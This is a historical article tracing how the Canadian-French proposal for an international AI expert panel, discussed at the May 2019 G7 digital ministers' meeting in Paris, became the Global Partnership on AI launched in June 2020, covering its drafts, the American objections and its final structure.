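# The 2019 G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris and the origins of the Global Partnership on AI

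## The Canadian and French proposal of 2018

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and outside experts work together on artificial intelligence policy. It began as an international panel of experts that Canada and France proposed in June 2018. In May 2019 the two countries took a draft design for the panel to a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The United States resisted the plan, and the panel's name and much of its design changed before it opened in June 2020 with a secretariat at the OECD. The OECD's own work on AI joined it under the GPAI name in July 2024.

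### How the G7 and the OECD work

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), with the European Union taking part. It has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. The presidency rotates each calendar year, and the member holding it sets the agenda and hosts the meetings. Canada and France, the panel's two sponsors, held the presidency in 2018 and 2019. The United States, the country most reluctant to join them, held it in 2020.

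Each presidency builds up to a summit of leaders. In the preceding months, the leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, negotiate the summit's texts in what is known as the sherpa track. Ministers responsible for finance, employment, digital affairs and so on also meet during the year and issue their own texts. Some of these are declarations, whose wording every member has to accept, so a single government can hold up a sentence or the whole document. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that months of negotiations preceded the declaration digital ministers issued in Paris in May 2026, in which they write jointly as "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". A chair's summary is the presidency's own account of a meeting. It doesn't need other governments' consent, so a government that dislikes a passage can later say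 it never agreed to it. Neither kind of text is legally binding.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris. At the end of 2018 it had 36 member countries, including all of the G7. Its permanent staff gather statistics, compare national policies and support the committees in which government officials draft common standards. One of those standards is the OECD Recommendation on AI, which the member countries and six others adopted on 22 May 2019. A government that adopts a Recommendation makes a political commitment to follow it but is not legally bound to do so.

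The Recommendation's five principles concern anyone who builds or runs AI systems. AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results, and be secure and safe, and those who run it should be accountable for how it functions. Under five further recommendations, governments should fund research, support the data and infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their rules, prepare workers and cooperate across borders. An OECD expert group of more than fifty people worked on the principles between September 2018 and February 2019, while Canada and France were working out their panel. Unlike the Recommendation, which sets out what governments should aim for, the panel would have informed them of what experts knew.

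### From the March statement to the study group

The G7's innovation ministers had agreed a statement on AI before anyone proposed a panel. They met with the employment ministers in Montréal on 27 and 28 March 2018. The main part of the papers that the G7 (2018) issued afterwards is a summary by the chairs, written in the third person ("Employment Ministers discussed"). The statement on AI is an annex and opens in the first person plural, as a declaration does.

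In that annex the ministers addressed three themes: economic growth from AI, trust in it, and the inclusion of people it might leave behind. They relied heavily on companies to build trust, favouring industry-led safety processes, industry-led guidance on human intervention in automated decisions, and voluntary technical standards. They also opposed unjustified requirements to store data inside a country, and rules that require companies to hand over source code to enter a market. The ministers were also concerned about personal data, as news that a British firm had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users was only days old. Rappler, a news site, quoted the Canadian minister Jean-Yves Duclos warning that people could lose control of their own data through such concentrations of information.

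As next steps, the ministers wanted a conference in Canada in the autumn with companies, academics and civil society, and a continuing dialogue that the OECD would support "in its multistakeholder convener role". They did not ask for a new institution and, if anything, assumed that the OECD would do the convening.

Ten weeks later, two G7 members, Canada and France, proposed a new body. Emmanuel Macron, the President of France, visited Canada just before the leaders' summit at Charlevoix, in Quebec, and on 7 June he and Justin Trudeau, the Canadian Prime Minister, announced a joint statement on AI. Navdeep Bains, Canada's innovation minister, and Frédérique Vidal, France's research minister, signed it. The release from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2018) lists the statement among the results of a bilateral visit, alongside a €75 million fund for French and Canadian companies.

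Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* reaffirmed the March statement but shifted its emphasis. In March the ministers had recalled an earlier G7 vision of human-centric AI "for innovation and economic growth". Canada and France kept both aims but put human rights, inclusion and diversity first. They called for an "international study group" of government experts, joined by recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. The group was to have a small permanent structure and "must be able to work independently". A task force, open to other interested parties, would recommend how to set up the group and report by the end of the year, with the results "shared within the G7".

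The G7 was to hear about the plan but had not adopted it. *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018), from CIFAR, the research institute that runs Canada's national AI strategy, said that other nations would be invited later. Two days after the bilateral statement, the G7 leaders at Charlevoix did agree on a text about AI, the *Charlevoix common vision for the future of artificial intelligence* (2018), one of eight declarations they issued that day. The commitments highlighted in Digital Watch's *G7 leaders agree on a common vision for the future of AI* include promoting human-centric AI, investing in research that generates public trust, and supporting lifelong learning and retraining, all close to what the ministers had written in March.

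The sponsors treated the two June texts as separate, though they are easy to confuse because the same prime minister hosted both occasions within 48 hours. In its background notes, the French government's *Le Canada et la France œuvrent aux côtés de la communauté internationale* (2019) placed the panel under the Franco-Canadian statement and listed the Charlevoix vision separately, as part of Canada's work as G7 chair.

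### "An equivalent of the renowned IPCC"

On 12 November 2018, Macron spoke at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting that Paris was hosting that year. He promised to use France's coming G7 presidency to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence" (Macron, 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*). The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assesses climate research for the world's governments. It was unusually prominent in the news because it had published its report on global warming of 1.5°C five weeks earlier.

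Macron wanted the new body to work with scientists, innovators and civil society. The OECD would support it on innovation, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, would support it on ethics, which Macron considered essential to a genuine IPCC for AI. His argument about internet regulation in the rest of the speech helps explain this mix. He described a "Californian" internet run by powerful private companies and a "Chinese" one controlled by the state, and he argued for a path between them in which governments, companies and civil society would regulate together. A panel that included all three fits that argument fairly well, though it is less clear that it fits the model of the IPCC.

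### The mandate of December 2018

The conference that the ministers had ordered in March took place in Montréal on 6 December. The Canadian government had commissioned discussion papers for it. One of them, *Responsabilité en matière d'IA* (Millar, Barron and colleagues, 2018), dealt with accountability and carried a notice that it did not represent the positions of the G7 or its members. At the conference, Trudeau and Mounir Mahjoubi, France's secretary of state for digital affairs, announced the mandate of what they now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI).

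Mahjoubi made the December 2018 announcement for France, though some later accounts name Cédric O, who succeeded him only at the end of March 2019. *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI* (McIntyre, 2018), published the day after the announcement, named Mahjoubi, as did SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, a few days later. The confusion probably began with the press releases of May 2019, when O held the office. The French government's release and the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) credited the December announcement to "the French secretary of state" without naming him.

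The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published the mandate, which is about a page long. The panel's mission was "to support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", based, as in June, on human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and growth. The panel would produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members" and set up working groups or similar arrangements, partly to share information. It would also follow what others were doing in the G7 countries, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations, to find gaps and help governments coordinate.

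Canada and France listed six perspectives from which the panel should look at AI: scientific and technological progress, economic change, human rights, society as a whole, geopolitics and cultural diversity. They also listed eight themes as examples: how organisations collect data and who can access it; who controls data and what that means for privacy; people's trust in AI; their willingness to adopt it; the future of work; law, justice and governance; human rights in the responsible use of AI; and equity, responsibility and the public good.

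The mandate omits the word "independently" and the small permanent structure, both of which had appeared in June. The two governments also did not define who the "members" were or how the panel would choose its experts. The draft declaration and organisation chart of May 2019 addressed some of these points.

### How far the comparison with the IPCC holds

The "study group" had become an "International Panel", one word away from the IPCC's "Intergovernmental Panel", and the French names of the two bodies are just as close. The June statement also resembled the IPCC's governing principles, which give it the task of assessing "scientific, technical and socio-economic information relevant to understanding" the risks of climate change. Canada and France had asked their study group to analyse the "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" needed for a better understanding of AI. The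 similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the phrase is missing from the December mandate, even though the project's new name was closer to the IPCC's.

The proposed panel most closely resembles the IPCC in who commissions its work. The IPCC's 195 member governments decide in plenary session which reports to prepare and agree an outline for each. They also respond to requests from the UN climate negotiations, which is how the 1.5°C report began. Reports "at the request of its members" could have worked in much the same way if the panel's members were governments. The mandate does not specify whether one member could order a report or whether all of them had to agree.

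The two bodies differ more in who writes their reports. For an IPCC report, governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau, made up mostly of scientists, picks the authors from the nominations. The authors assess published research rather than doing new research for the report, and they answer comments from outside experts and governments on successive drafts. Some authors work for companies or government agencies, but they are chosen for their expertise and go through the same review as everyone else. The AI panel would have drawn on contributors from science, industry, civil society and governments, with no procedure for selecting authors and no rule about what counted as evidence. That would have brought in knowledge that AI companies don't publish, but it would also have let the companies help to assess their own products, and the mandate has no provision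 for dealing with that.

Unlike the IPCC, the AI panel had no step in which governments approved its work. When IPCC authors finish a report, government delegates go through its summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus before it passes. The authors attend to make sure that each sentence agrees with the science. The process is slow, and content can be lost. In 2014, for example, governments struck out figures that grouped emissions by countries' income. But approval also makes it hard for any government to disown the result. Barbut (2025), speaking as France's environment minister, praised the IPCC for combining the best science with "international legitimacy", and much of that legitimacy comes from government approval. Without this step, the AI panel's experts might have written more freely, but governments would have had no part in the conclusions and could have ignored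 them with few consequences.

The proposed panel also differed from the IPCC in subject, though less neatly than a contrast between settled science and open policy questions suggests. IPCC reports cover plenty of unsettled science, with a stated level of confidence for each main finding, and one of the IPCC's three working groups deals with ways of cutting emissions, which is a politically contested subject. But the IPCC's rules require its reports to be neutral with respect to policy, so authors can say what a carbon tax would probably do, but not that a country should have one. Canada and France wanted their panel to "guide AI policy development", and on several of its themes, such as equity or justice, the disagreement is largely about values, which a survey of the literature can describe but not settle.

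At the end of 2018, the Canadian and French proposal therefore resembled a standing advisory body with a research arm more than an IPCC. The shortage of members was the more pressing problem. According to McIntyre, Mahjoubi said in Montréal that some members of the G7 and the EU had shown interest, which implies that none had yet publicly signed up. Recruiting them now fell mainly to France, which took over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2019.

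## The Paris meeting of May 2019 and the draft design of the panel

France hosted the G7's digital ministers in Paris on 15 May 2019, four and a half months into its presidency. Cédric O, the French secretary of state for digital affairs, chaired the meeting at the economy ministry under the theme "Building Digital Trust Together". His ministry called the meeting informal in a press release issued that day, *Réunion informelle des ministres du Numérique du G7* (2019).

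All the G7 members took part, along with Australia, Chile, India and New Zealand, which France described as "other democracies" and had picked to represent different continents. The OECD, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, also attended. Not every delegation was led by a minister. India's IT ministry announced that its top civil servant was leading the Indian delegation, in a message reproduced by the Indian trade publication Electronics B2B (2019). Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, led the American delegation, according to a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel (*Michael Kratsios*).

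Companies and civil society groups attended only a working lunch on online harms. Governments and international organisations therefore seem to have discussed the panel among themselves, although its sponsors wanted industry, researchers and civil society to help run it.

AI was the first of three agenda items. The second was online harms. The participants wanted platforms to be more transparent and to remove illegal content promptly, and they took note of an early draft of a charter for a free and safe internet. Every G7 member except the United States later signed the charter, according to Access Now's *G7 internet charter has its foundations right* (2019). The third item was data-driven technologies and digital infrastructure, where the participants weighed the benefits of 5G mobile networks against risks to security, privacy and intellectual property.

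### How the participants received the panel

France published the results of the meeting as the G7's *Chair's Summary*. France was describing the reception of its own proposal and had good reason to make that reception sound warm, so the summary's choice of verbs deserves some attention.

In the section on AI, the participants "acknowledged" that they needed to cooperate more. They "welcomed" international initiatives on AI, and France named the work of the three previous G7 presidencies (Japan, Italy and Canada) and the OECD Recommendation on AI as examples. They also "discussed" the work of the G20 (chaired by Japan that year), the European Commission's policy paper on human-centric AI, the ITU's annual AI for Good summit and UNESCO's work on ethics. Finally, they "discussed" the panel, "its objectives and the means" of achieving them.

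France probably used "discussed" for activities that were unfinished or belonged to others, rather than to record a refusal. It used the same verb for the ITU's summit and the Commission's paper, and nobody supposes that the ministers refused those. Every G7 government had been a party to the earlier G7 texts and to the OECD negotiations, so all of them could easily welcome these. The United States, by contrast, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. The panel was a Canadian and French project. It could be counted among the "various international initiatives", but France didn't name it there, and surely would have done so if the others had let it. Eleven months after the two countries proposed the panel, the G7 as a group had still not endorsed it.

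The panel also faced competition from the ITU at the meeting. In *G7 Digital Ministerial Meeting*, Johnson (2019), speaking for the ITU in the AI session, promoted its summit as the leading UN platform for global dialogue on AI. He did not mention the panel, but he pointed out that the ITU already had 193 governments and some 900 companies, universities and other organisations as members, and he asked the G7 countries to stay active in its work on AI.

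The summary welcomed the OECD Recommendation a week before governments formally adopted it on 22 May (OECD, 2019). France probably did not add this sentence later, because its press release of 15 May already linked to the summary. Presumably the OECD governments had settled the wording by then and only the formal adoption remained. The OECD thus had a finished text that all seven countries were about to adopt, while Canada and France had drafts that they did not publish until the next day.

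### Who expressed interest

France and Canada received "expressions of interest" in the panel from Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union. Counting the two sponsors, six of the seven G7 countries, the EU and half of the invited guests had shown interest. The United States, Australia and Chile are not on the list.

By expressing interest, these governments agreed to talk about the panel but did not promise to join it or pay for it. The sponsors were to "continue discussions with interested participants on the design of the Panel". In a statement on the G20 that June, the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, cited the discussions about launching the panel, along with the EU's own ethics guidelines and the OECD's.

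The list supports only the conclusion that the United States had not told the sponsors it was interested, or had not done so in a form they could publish. France recorded no American objection and gave no reason for the country's absence. The list is not evidence of the dislike of the plan that WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* later described. The United States was not against international agreement on AI as such. It could accept shared principles without wanting a new standing body, and it adopted the OECD Recommendation a week later. Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, wrote for the American government that this was the first significant step in a global approach to trustworthy AI.

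Australia may have stayed silent because it was three days away from a general election. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions*, an Australian government in that position ordinarily postpones international negotiations or only observes them. However, Australia did sign the Christchurch Call, a pledge against terrorist content online that New Zealand and France launched in Paris on the same day. The Times Kuwait's *G7 to sign charter on tech regulation* (2019) named Australia among the signatories and the United States as the country that stayed out. The election is therefore only a possible explanation for Australia's silence, and there is no comparable explanation for Chile's.

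The panel's sponsors failed to win over Australia, Chile and the United States, though all three adopted the OECD Recommendation that set out its principles. The sponsors did find at least one interested partner, India, among the countries that did not adopt it.

The lack of a joint declaration is not necessarily further evidence of a quarrel, since France used both declarations and chair's summaries during its presidency. Five days earlier, also in Paris, the ministers for gender equality had agreed the declaration of the G7 (2019) on equality between women and men, with commitments in the first person plural. The finance ministers' meeting at Chantilly in July also ended in a summary, the G7's *Chair's Summary* (2019), in which they "reaffirmed the importance of their close cooperation". France had billed the digital meeting as informal, so it may never have sought a declaration there.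 Still, the innovation ministers had agreed a statement on AI in Montréal the year before, and the Paris meeting produced nothing comparable.

France then moved the panel to the sherpa track for the Biarritz summit of 24 to 26 August. It wrote that the discussion of online harms "will continue" in that track, but on the panel it wrote that "the G7 Presidency plans to continue these discussions". The second wording commits only France, though the difference is slight and may be an accident of drafting.

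### The draft declaration

On 16 May, Bains and O released a draft declaration and a draft organisational fact sheet without waiting for the sherpas. They announced both in the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community* (2019). The G7 does not appear in either draft. Governments would join as "Participants" by accepting the declaration, so in principle the panel could go ahead with whichever countries were willing.

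The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* would commit participants to making the panel a "global point of reference" for research results and best practices on AI, and to using it to bring international AI initiatives together. The mission closely follows the mandate of December 2018, with two adjustments. The panel would now guide the development and use of AI as well as its adoption. Economic growth, which the December mandate had included with human rights among the foundations of responsible AI, became an accompanying goal.

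The ten "shared values" were new. Two concern rights and government. Participants would take an ethical approach to AI grounded in human rights, and they would protect democratic values and institutions, which the drafters took to include the free market and a free press. Three others concern who benefits from AI. Participants would align their AI work with the UN's development goals for 2030, use AI to include vulnerable and marginalised people, and close the digital divides that keep some populations from benefiting, with particular attention to developing countries and to women and girls.

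Another two values apply to AI systems and the people who build or use them. Under transparency and openness, participants would support transparent AI decisions and encourage investment in open datasets, open models and open-source software. Under trust and accountability, they would rely on data protection, digital security and frameworks for privacy and ethics. Another value, an economic one, is innovation across sectors, with inclusive and sustainable growth. Under the remaining two, participants would involve companies, researchers and civil society in their work and collaborate on science.

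Much of this overlaps with the OECD Recommendation, except on safety. The Recommendation has a separate principle on security and safety, while Canada and France mentioned only "digital security", in the item on accountability. The Canadian and French list also covers development and inequality much more broadly, which fits France's theme for the AI session in Paris, the use of AI to reduce inequalities.

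Canada and France conceded that the values "may be in tension with one another". They gave no examples, but open datasets can expose personal information that the item on accountability is meant to protect, and stricter accountability can slow the innovation that another item promotes. Participants would have to "prioritize their efforts as appropriate" and read the values together. Acknowledging conflicts is more honest than ignoring them, but letting participants set priorities makes the commitment hard to test, because a government that neglected one value could always reply that it had given priority to another.

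Governments would commit to these values "in their development, use and adoption of AI", so the commitment would cover their conduct at home as well as the panel's work. A country can belong to the IPCC, by contrast, without endorsing any view of how to run an economy or a press. With this declaration, Canada and France were designing a panel for like-minded states. China, for instance, would have found the item on democracy hard to sign. If the United States stayed out as well, the panel would lack the two countries with the largest AI industries.

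Under the draft's final clause, participants should review both the declaration and the panel's governance within three years of the launch to decide "whether and how the initiative should be adjusted". The clause sets no expiry date, so a failed review would not by itself have closed the panel.

### The draft organisation

The fact sheet, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), consists of a chart and a few lines of explanation. In its French-language release, the French government presented the fact sheet as only "premières indications" (first indications) of the structure it had in mind.

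An annual high-level meeting at the top of the structure would provide "strategic direction". Canada and France did not specify who would attend, though the name suggests ministers. Below it, a steering committee would meet two or three times a year and oversee the panel together with the participating countries. States, industry, the scientific community and civil society would have representatives on the committee. The number of seats and the voting rules were still undecided, and both matter in a body where companies would sit beside the governments that regulate them.

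The experts would meet once a year in the Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary, which was to be both a conference and the body that carried out the panel's work plan. It would meet "to produce report", but a large conference can't write a serious report in a few days, so the working groups under it would probably have done most of the drafting. The chart gives three examples of these groups, on governance, innovation and development. In their announcement, Bains and O suggested technological development and the future of work as topics, so the list was evidently not final.

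The panel would "showcase key achievements in AI" and adopt reports on general developments and on six subjects: data and privacy, trust, use and adoption, the future of work, governance and law, and human rights. These subjects match the themes of the December mandate, except that the drafters merged the two themes on data and dropped the one on equity, responsibility and the public good, even though equity recurs throughout the declaration they published alongside. They also left unclear which body would adopt the reports. Adoption by the high-level meeting would have given governments something like the IPCC's approval step, while adoption by the plenary would have left the conclusions to the experts.

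A secretariat would handle administration, answer participants' questions and manage relations with other international bodies. The Canadian government called it an "independent Secretariat" in its fact sheet. The French government's version, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, is otherwise the same but has only "Secretariat". It is unclear which version came later or whether the two governments disagreed. In June 2018 they had wanted the experts to be able to work independently, but the May 2019 design did not guarantee this, and the Canadian version used "independent" only for the secretariat. *International AI ethics panel must be independent*, a *Nature* editorial published in August 2019, called for the group to be "shielded from undue influence".

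The strongest commitment in the design was that participating countries would agree to "consider and advance the observations and conclusions" of the panel. Countries could consider the conclusions by doing little more than reading them, but advancing them would take more, perhaps promoting them abroad or turning them into policy. Governments would have promised this before they knew what the conclusions were. The commitment appears in the fact sheet but not in the declaration that governments would accept. The declaration refers instead to terms of reference, which Bains and O did not release with the other documents.

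The two drafts specify that the panel's members would be countries, a point the mandate had left open. But they contain no procedure for choosing experts, no budget and no location for the secretariat.

Bains and O nevertheless announced that the panel would be "formally launched" at Biarritz. In the previous day's summary, France had planned only to continue the discussions until the summit, which would open a hundred days after the announcement. O also invited experts to suggest priorities for the panel's work at a Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris on 29 and 30 October. On 11 July, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Rapport d'activité 2019*, France's digital ambassador spoke in Paris at a presentation on the panel's progress.

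## From panel to partnership, August 2019 to June 2020

By the time the G7 leaders met at Biarritz in late August 2019, the panel had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI. In the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), they and the leaders of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa "acknowledge" the partnership, which they describe as a Canadian and French proposal, "as well as other related initiatives". They do not identify the other initiatives or commit to joining or funding the partnership.

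"Acknowledge" was stronger than the language of the Paris meeting, where the ministers had only "discussed" the panel, but weaker than "welcome", which the leaders used in the next sentence for the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI. The leaders were cooler still about other projects on the French agenda, writing only that they "were informed" about the internet charter and about a partnership for information and democracy.

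At Biarritz, the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work" on AI. They wanted to share multidisciplinary research results and best practices and to bring international initiatives together. This wording comes almost unchanged from the draft declaration that Canada and France had published in May, where it described the panel's purpose. The leaders used it to describe what the G7 would keep exploring, without committing to create a new body.

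Bains and O had announced in May that the panel would be "formally launched" at Biarritz. Eleven days after the summit, Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019) said only that the leaders had recently discussed the partnership. It confirmed that GPAI was the former panel but did not explain the new name, which no longer resembled the IPCC's and suggests countries working together more than experts delivering findings to governments.

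### The compliance score

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades members on whether they keep their summit promises. The *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) gave all seven countries and the EU full marks on the Biarritz promise on AI, for an average of 100%.

Byrd divided the promise into four parts: exploring ways to understand AI better, exploring ways to share research results, exploring ways to share best practices, and supporting the development of international best practices. A member scored +1 for acting on at least three parts, 0 for two, and −1 for one or none.

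The result is poor evidence about GPAI, because the promise doesn't mention GPAI and almost any official activity on AI could count towards it. Canada's record includes a podcast on AI and regulation, a list of companies that could sell AI to the government, and CAD 74.7 million of public and private money for industrial projects. France's includes research funding in the 2020 budget and a call for projects on AI in health care. Byrd also counted GPAI, but members could comply without it. The United States held up the partnership and stayed out of it for nine of the fourteen months assessed, yet it got full marks, as did every other member, including those that built GPAI.

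### Building without the United States

After Biarritz, Canada and France proceeded as if the launch were certain. On 6 September, Bains and Nadine Girault, Quebec's minister of international relations, announced a centre in Montréal to support GPAI's experts. GPAI's founders called such an institute a "Centre of Expertise", while GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) uses the term "Expert Support Centre".

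The federal government promised the centre up to CAD 10 million over five years from its opening. Quebec's share was CAD 5 million, which it had already granted to Montréal International, the city's investment agency, to create or attract an international AI organisation. In return, Quebec was to have a special role within Canada's delegation to GPAI.

The Canadian government gave the centre some national tasks, such as studying how to strengthen Canada's capacity to commercialise and adopt AI, and supporting the federal advisory council on AI. Girault's government presented the centre as the result of a long effort to bring an international AI body to Montréal. Those aims are legitimate, but they fit a little awkwardly with an organisation meant to serve all its members.

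France held its Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris at the end of October. In May, the sponsors had planned for the forum to provide priorities for a panel that would already exist by then. The organisers later billed it as the "formal launch pad" for GPAI, in a description published by the Italian research group KDD Lab. A programme committee assembled by the French research bodies CNRS and Inria put on five workshops and eight plenary sessions, according to the Programme National de Recherche en IA (2019).

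Only invited guests could attend. Geist (2019), a Canadian law professor who was one of them, complained in *The Global Forum on AI for Humanity* that this global forum had "excluded the globe". Geist also saw the event as part of a French effort to lead on a new regulatory framework for AI, a "third way" distinct from the Chinese and American approaches. Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* gave a milder account, in which the organisers wanted agreement on how GPAI might work before turning to specific policy proposals.

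At the forum, Macron settled a question the May drafts had left open. GPAI would have a secretariat at the OECD and two expert support centres, the one in Montréal and another in Paris under Inria, according to *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a notice from the French chamber of commerce in Singapore.

### The American objection

By the end of 2019, the United States was the only G7 country that had not agreed. That December in Washington, O raised the matter with Kratsios, by then the US chief technology officer, and afterwards told WIRED (2020) that "there is a common consensus but for one country".

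Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, explained the American position to WIRED. She feared that the group could be "too heavy-handed" and stifle AI development. It also seemed likely to duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of experts to advise governments and a set of principles that Parker did not consider too restrictive.

The May drafts gave little basis for the fear of heavy-handedness. GPAI's advice would bind nobody, and, as WIRED pointed out, GPAI would have no means of regulating companies. Parker's worry makes more sense as a prediction that such a body might lead to regulation, and the French did little to calm it. O expressed some sympathy for the concern about American companies but argued that without international coordination, harmful uses of AI could flourish, citing China's use of facial recognition to strengthen its security apparatus. Western countries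 that did not want this model, O said, needed "some rules that must be common".

The American objection that GPAI would duplicate the OECD's work was stronger than the objection that it would be restrictive, because the draft declaration overlapped so much with the OECD Recommendation. Canada and France replied that the OECD would partly support GPAI and that GPAI would complement the OECD's other programmes. The two objections were also in tension, since a body that merely repeated the OECD's work would have been wasteful rather than restrictive.

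The six other G7 countries and several more went ahead without waiting for the United States. A Canadian government spokesman told WIRED that they were meeting every two weeks and aimed to launch in "early 2020". The United States could probably no longer prevent GPAI by then and could only decline to join.

### The reversal of May 2020

The partnership did not launch in early 2020. Kratsios announced on 27 May that the United States would join, a day before it was to lead a video meeting of the G7's science and technology ministers.

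Kratsios's main argument was about China. In a *Wall Street Journal* article, an extract of which survives as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its pandemic response, and colour codes to decide who had to quarantine. He argued that the G7, by contrast, could shape AI to respect fundamental rights.

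Kratsios also objected to Chinese companies' attempts to shape facial recognition standards at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery* reported that the article likened GPAI to the Prague Proposals on 5G security and the Blue Dot Network for infrastructure, both in effect efforts to limit Chinese influence. In *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (Chafkin, 2020), Kratsios conceded that the Trump administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements, but considered this one important as a check on China.

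The appeal to shared democratic values determined who could be a member. "The CCP and China will not be able to join this organization", Kratsios told Fox News, saying that they did not meet its principles.

Kratsios also said that GPAI had changed from an earlier plan that was "overly focused on regulation" and put too little emphasis on research, development and commercialisation. The Americans were satisfied after a year of negotiations. Kratsios told the Associated Press that they had taken care to establish that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". WIC News published the AP report as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020).

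China can't be the whole explanation, because O had already made the argument about Chinese surveillance in December without persuading the Americans. O wanted democracies to agree on common rules, whereas Kratsios, making the same argument in May, wanted them to join a group that would not write any. By then relations with China had worsened, and the pandemic had produced new examples of surveillance. The United States also held the G7 presidency in 2020, so if it had stayed out, the other members would have had to launch GPAI without the country that was chairing the group.

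There was another reason to join, which Kratsios did not give. Kay Mathiesen, who studies computer ethics at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press that American technology companies might have had to follow rules developed by the rest of the G7 even if their own government did not join. By joining, the government could at least influence what GPAI recommended.

The account of the changed scope comes from Kratsios, who had to explain a reversal and had good reason to present it as a victory. The French launch notice mentions no concession, only two years' work to carry out the June 2018 statement. But other documents support Kratsios on the substance. In May 2019 the Government of Canada had wanted the panel to foster "coordination on AI policy development". GPAI's *General Introduction*, a presentation from November 2020, gives the corresponding aim as "coordination on applied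 AI issues". The 2022 terms of reference, though a later revision, go further. Under them, members take on no legally binding obligations, and GPAI concentrates on applying AI principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy".

Kratsios may still have overstated how much there was to win. The May 2019 drafts contain no provision for setting standards, so on that point the Americans won a concession on something Canada and France had not formally proposed.

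### The two launch dates

Some accounts date GPAI's launch to 28 May 2020 and others to 15 June. The May date comes from the G7 science ministers' declaration on COVID-19 (G7, 2020), in which they "intend to work collaboratively" on tasks that include using supercomputers, launching GPAI and expanding broadband. The ministers had only agreed to launch GPAI, and Kratsios told Fox News that the official launch would follow in several weeks. But the Associated Press, FedScoop and Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) reported that it had launched that day.

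On 15 June the fifteen founding members issued GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Government of Canada called this the official launch, and the OECD (2020) described GPAI as "launched today". 15 June is the better launch date, though the founders noted that the EU had yet to complete its formal accession and that the secretariat was in the final stages of being set up.

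All nine governments and institutions on the Paris list of May 2019, including the sponsors, became founding members of the partnership. The United States and Australia, which were not on that list, also joined as founders, as did Mexico, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. Chile, which was also missing from the list, did not join them.

### How GPAI worked

GPAI had two governing bodies, a council and a steering committee. The joint statement contains little about either. The fullest early description is in GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), from seventeen months after the launch. By then the council consisted of ministers or deputy ministers from all the members. It set GPAI's direction and made the final decisions, including whether to admit new members, which required a two-thirds vote.

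The steering committee turned the council's direction into work plans and set up working groups. It had five government representatives and six from outside government, a balance that the May drafts had left undecided. Members from outside government therefore had a majority of one, but the committee answered to a council of governments.

The experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary, a name kept from the May 2019 chart. By 2021 it had between 100 and 150 members, who took part as individuals and were expected to volunteer six to eight hours a month. Governments nominated most of them. GPAI admitted its first fifteen self-nominated experts only in 2021, so governments had presumably chosen all the members before then. *Nature*'s editors had asked in 2019 for a group safe from undue influence, and they might have wanted the experts to be more independent of governments.

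The experts worked in four groups. The expert support centre in Montréal served the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the centre in Paris served those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. A subgroup of the responsible AI group dealt with the pandemic. The centres provided research and administrative help and planned the experts' annual plenary, which Canada was to host for the first time in December 2020.

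The secretariat at the OECD served the council and the steering committee, and members paid for it mainly through voluntary contributions. The OECD became a permanent observer in the governing bodies, and its experts joined the working groups. It expected GPAI to supply technical evidence for its policy analysis, and its policy work to inform GPAI's discussions.

The design still drew partly on the IPCC. By 2021, GPAI described its task as an objective and transparent assessment of the "scientific, technical, and socio-economic information" that helps people understand AI's effects on society. This wording closely follows the IPCC's governing principles, including the phrase "options for adaptation and mitigation" that comes after it. But GPAI did not adopt the IPCC's procedures for review and government approval.

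### From the draft to the launch

The following table compares the drafts of May 2019 with the launch texts of June 2020.

| | Draft panel, May 2019 | GPAI, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A "global point of reference" for research results and best practices | To "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied work |
| Values text | Its own declaration, with ten shared values | The OECD Recommendation on AI |
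| Outputs | Reports on AI developments and on six subjects | Practical projects in four working groups, with early work on the pandemic |
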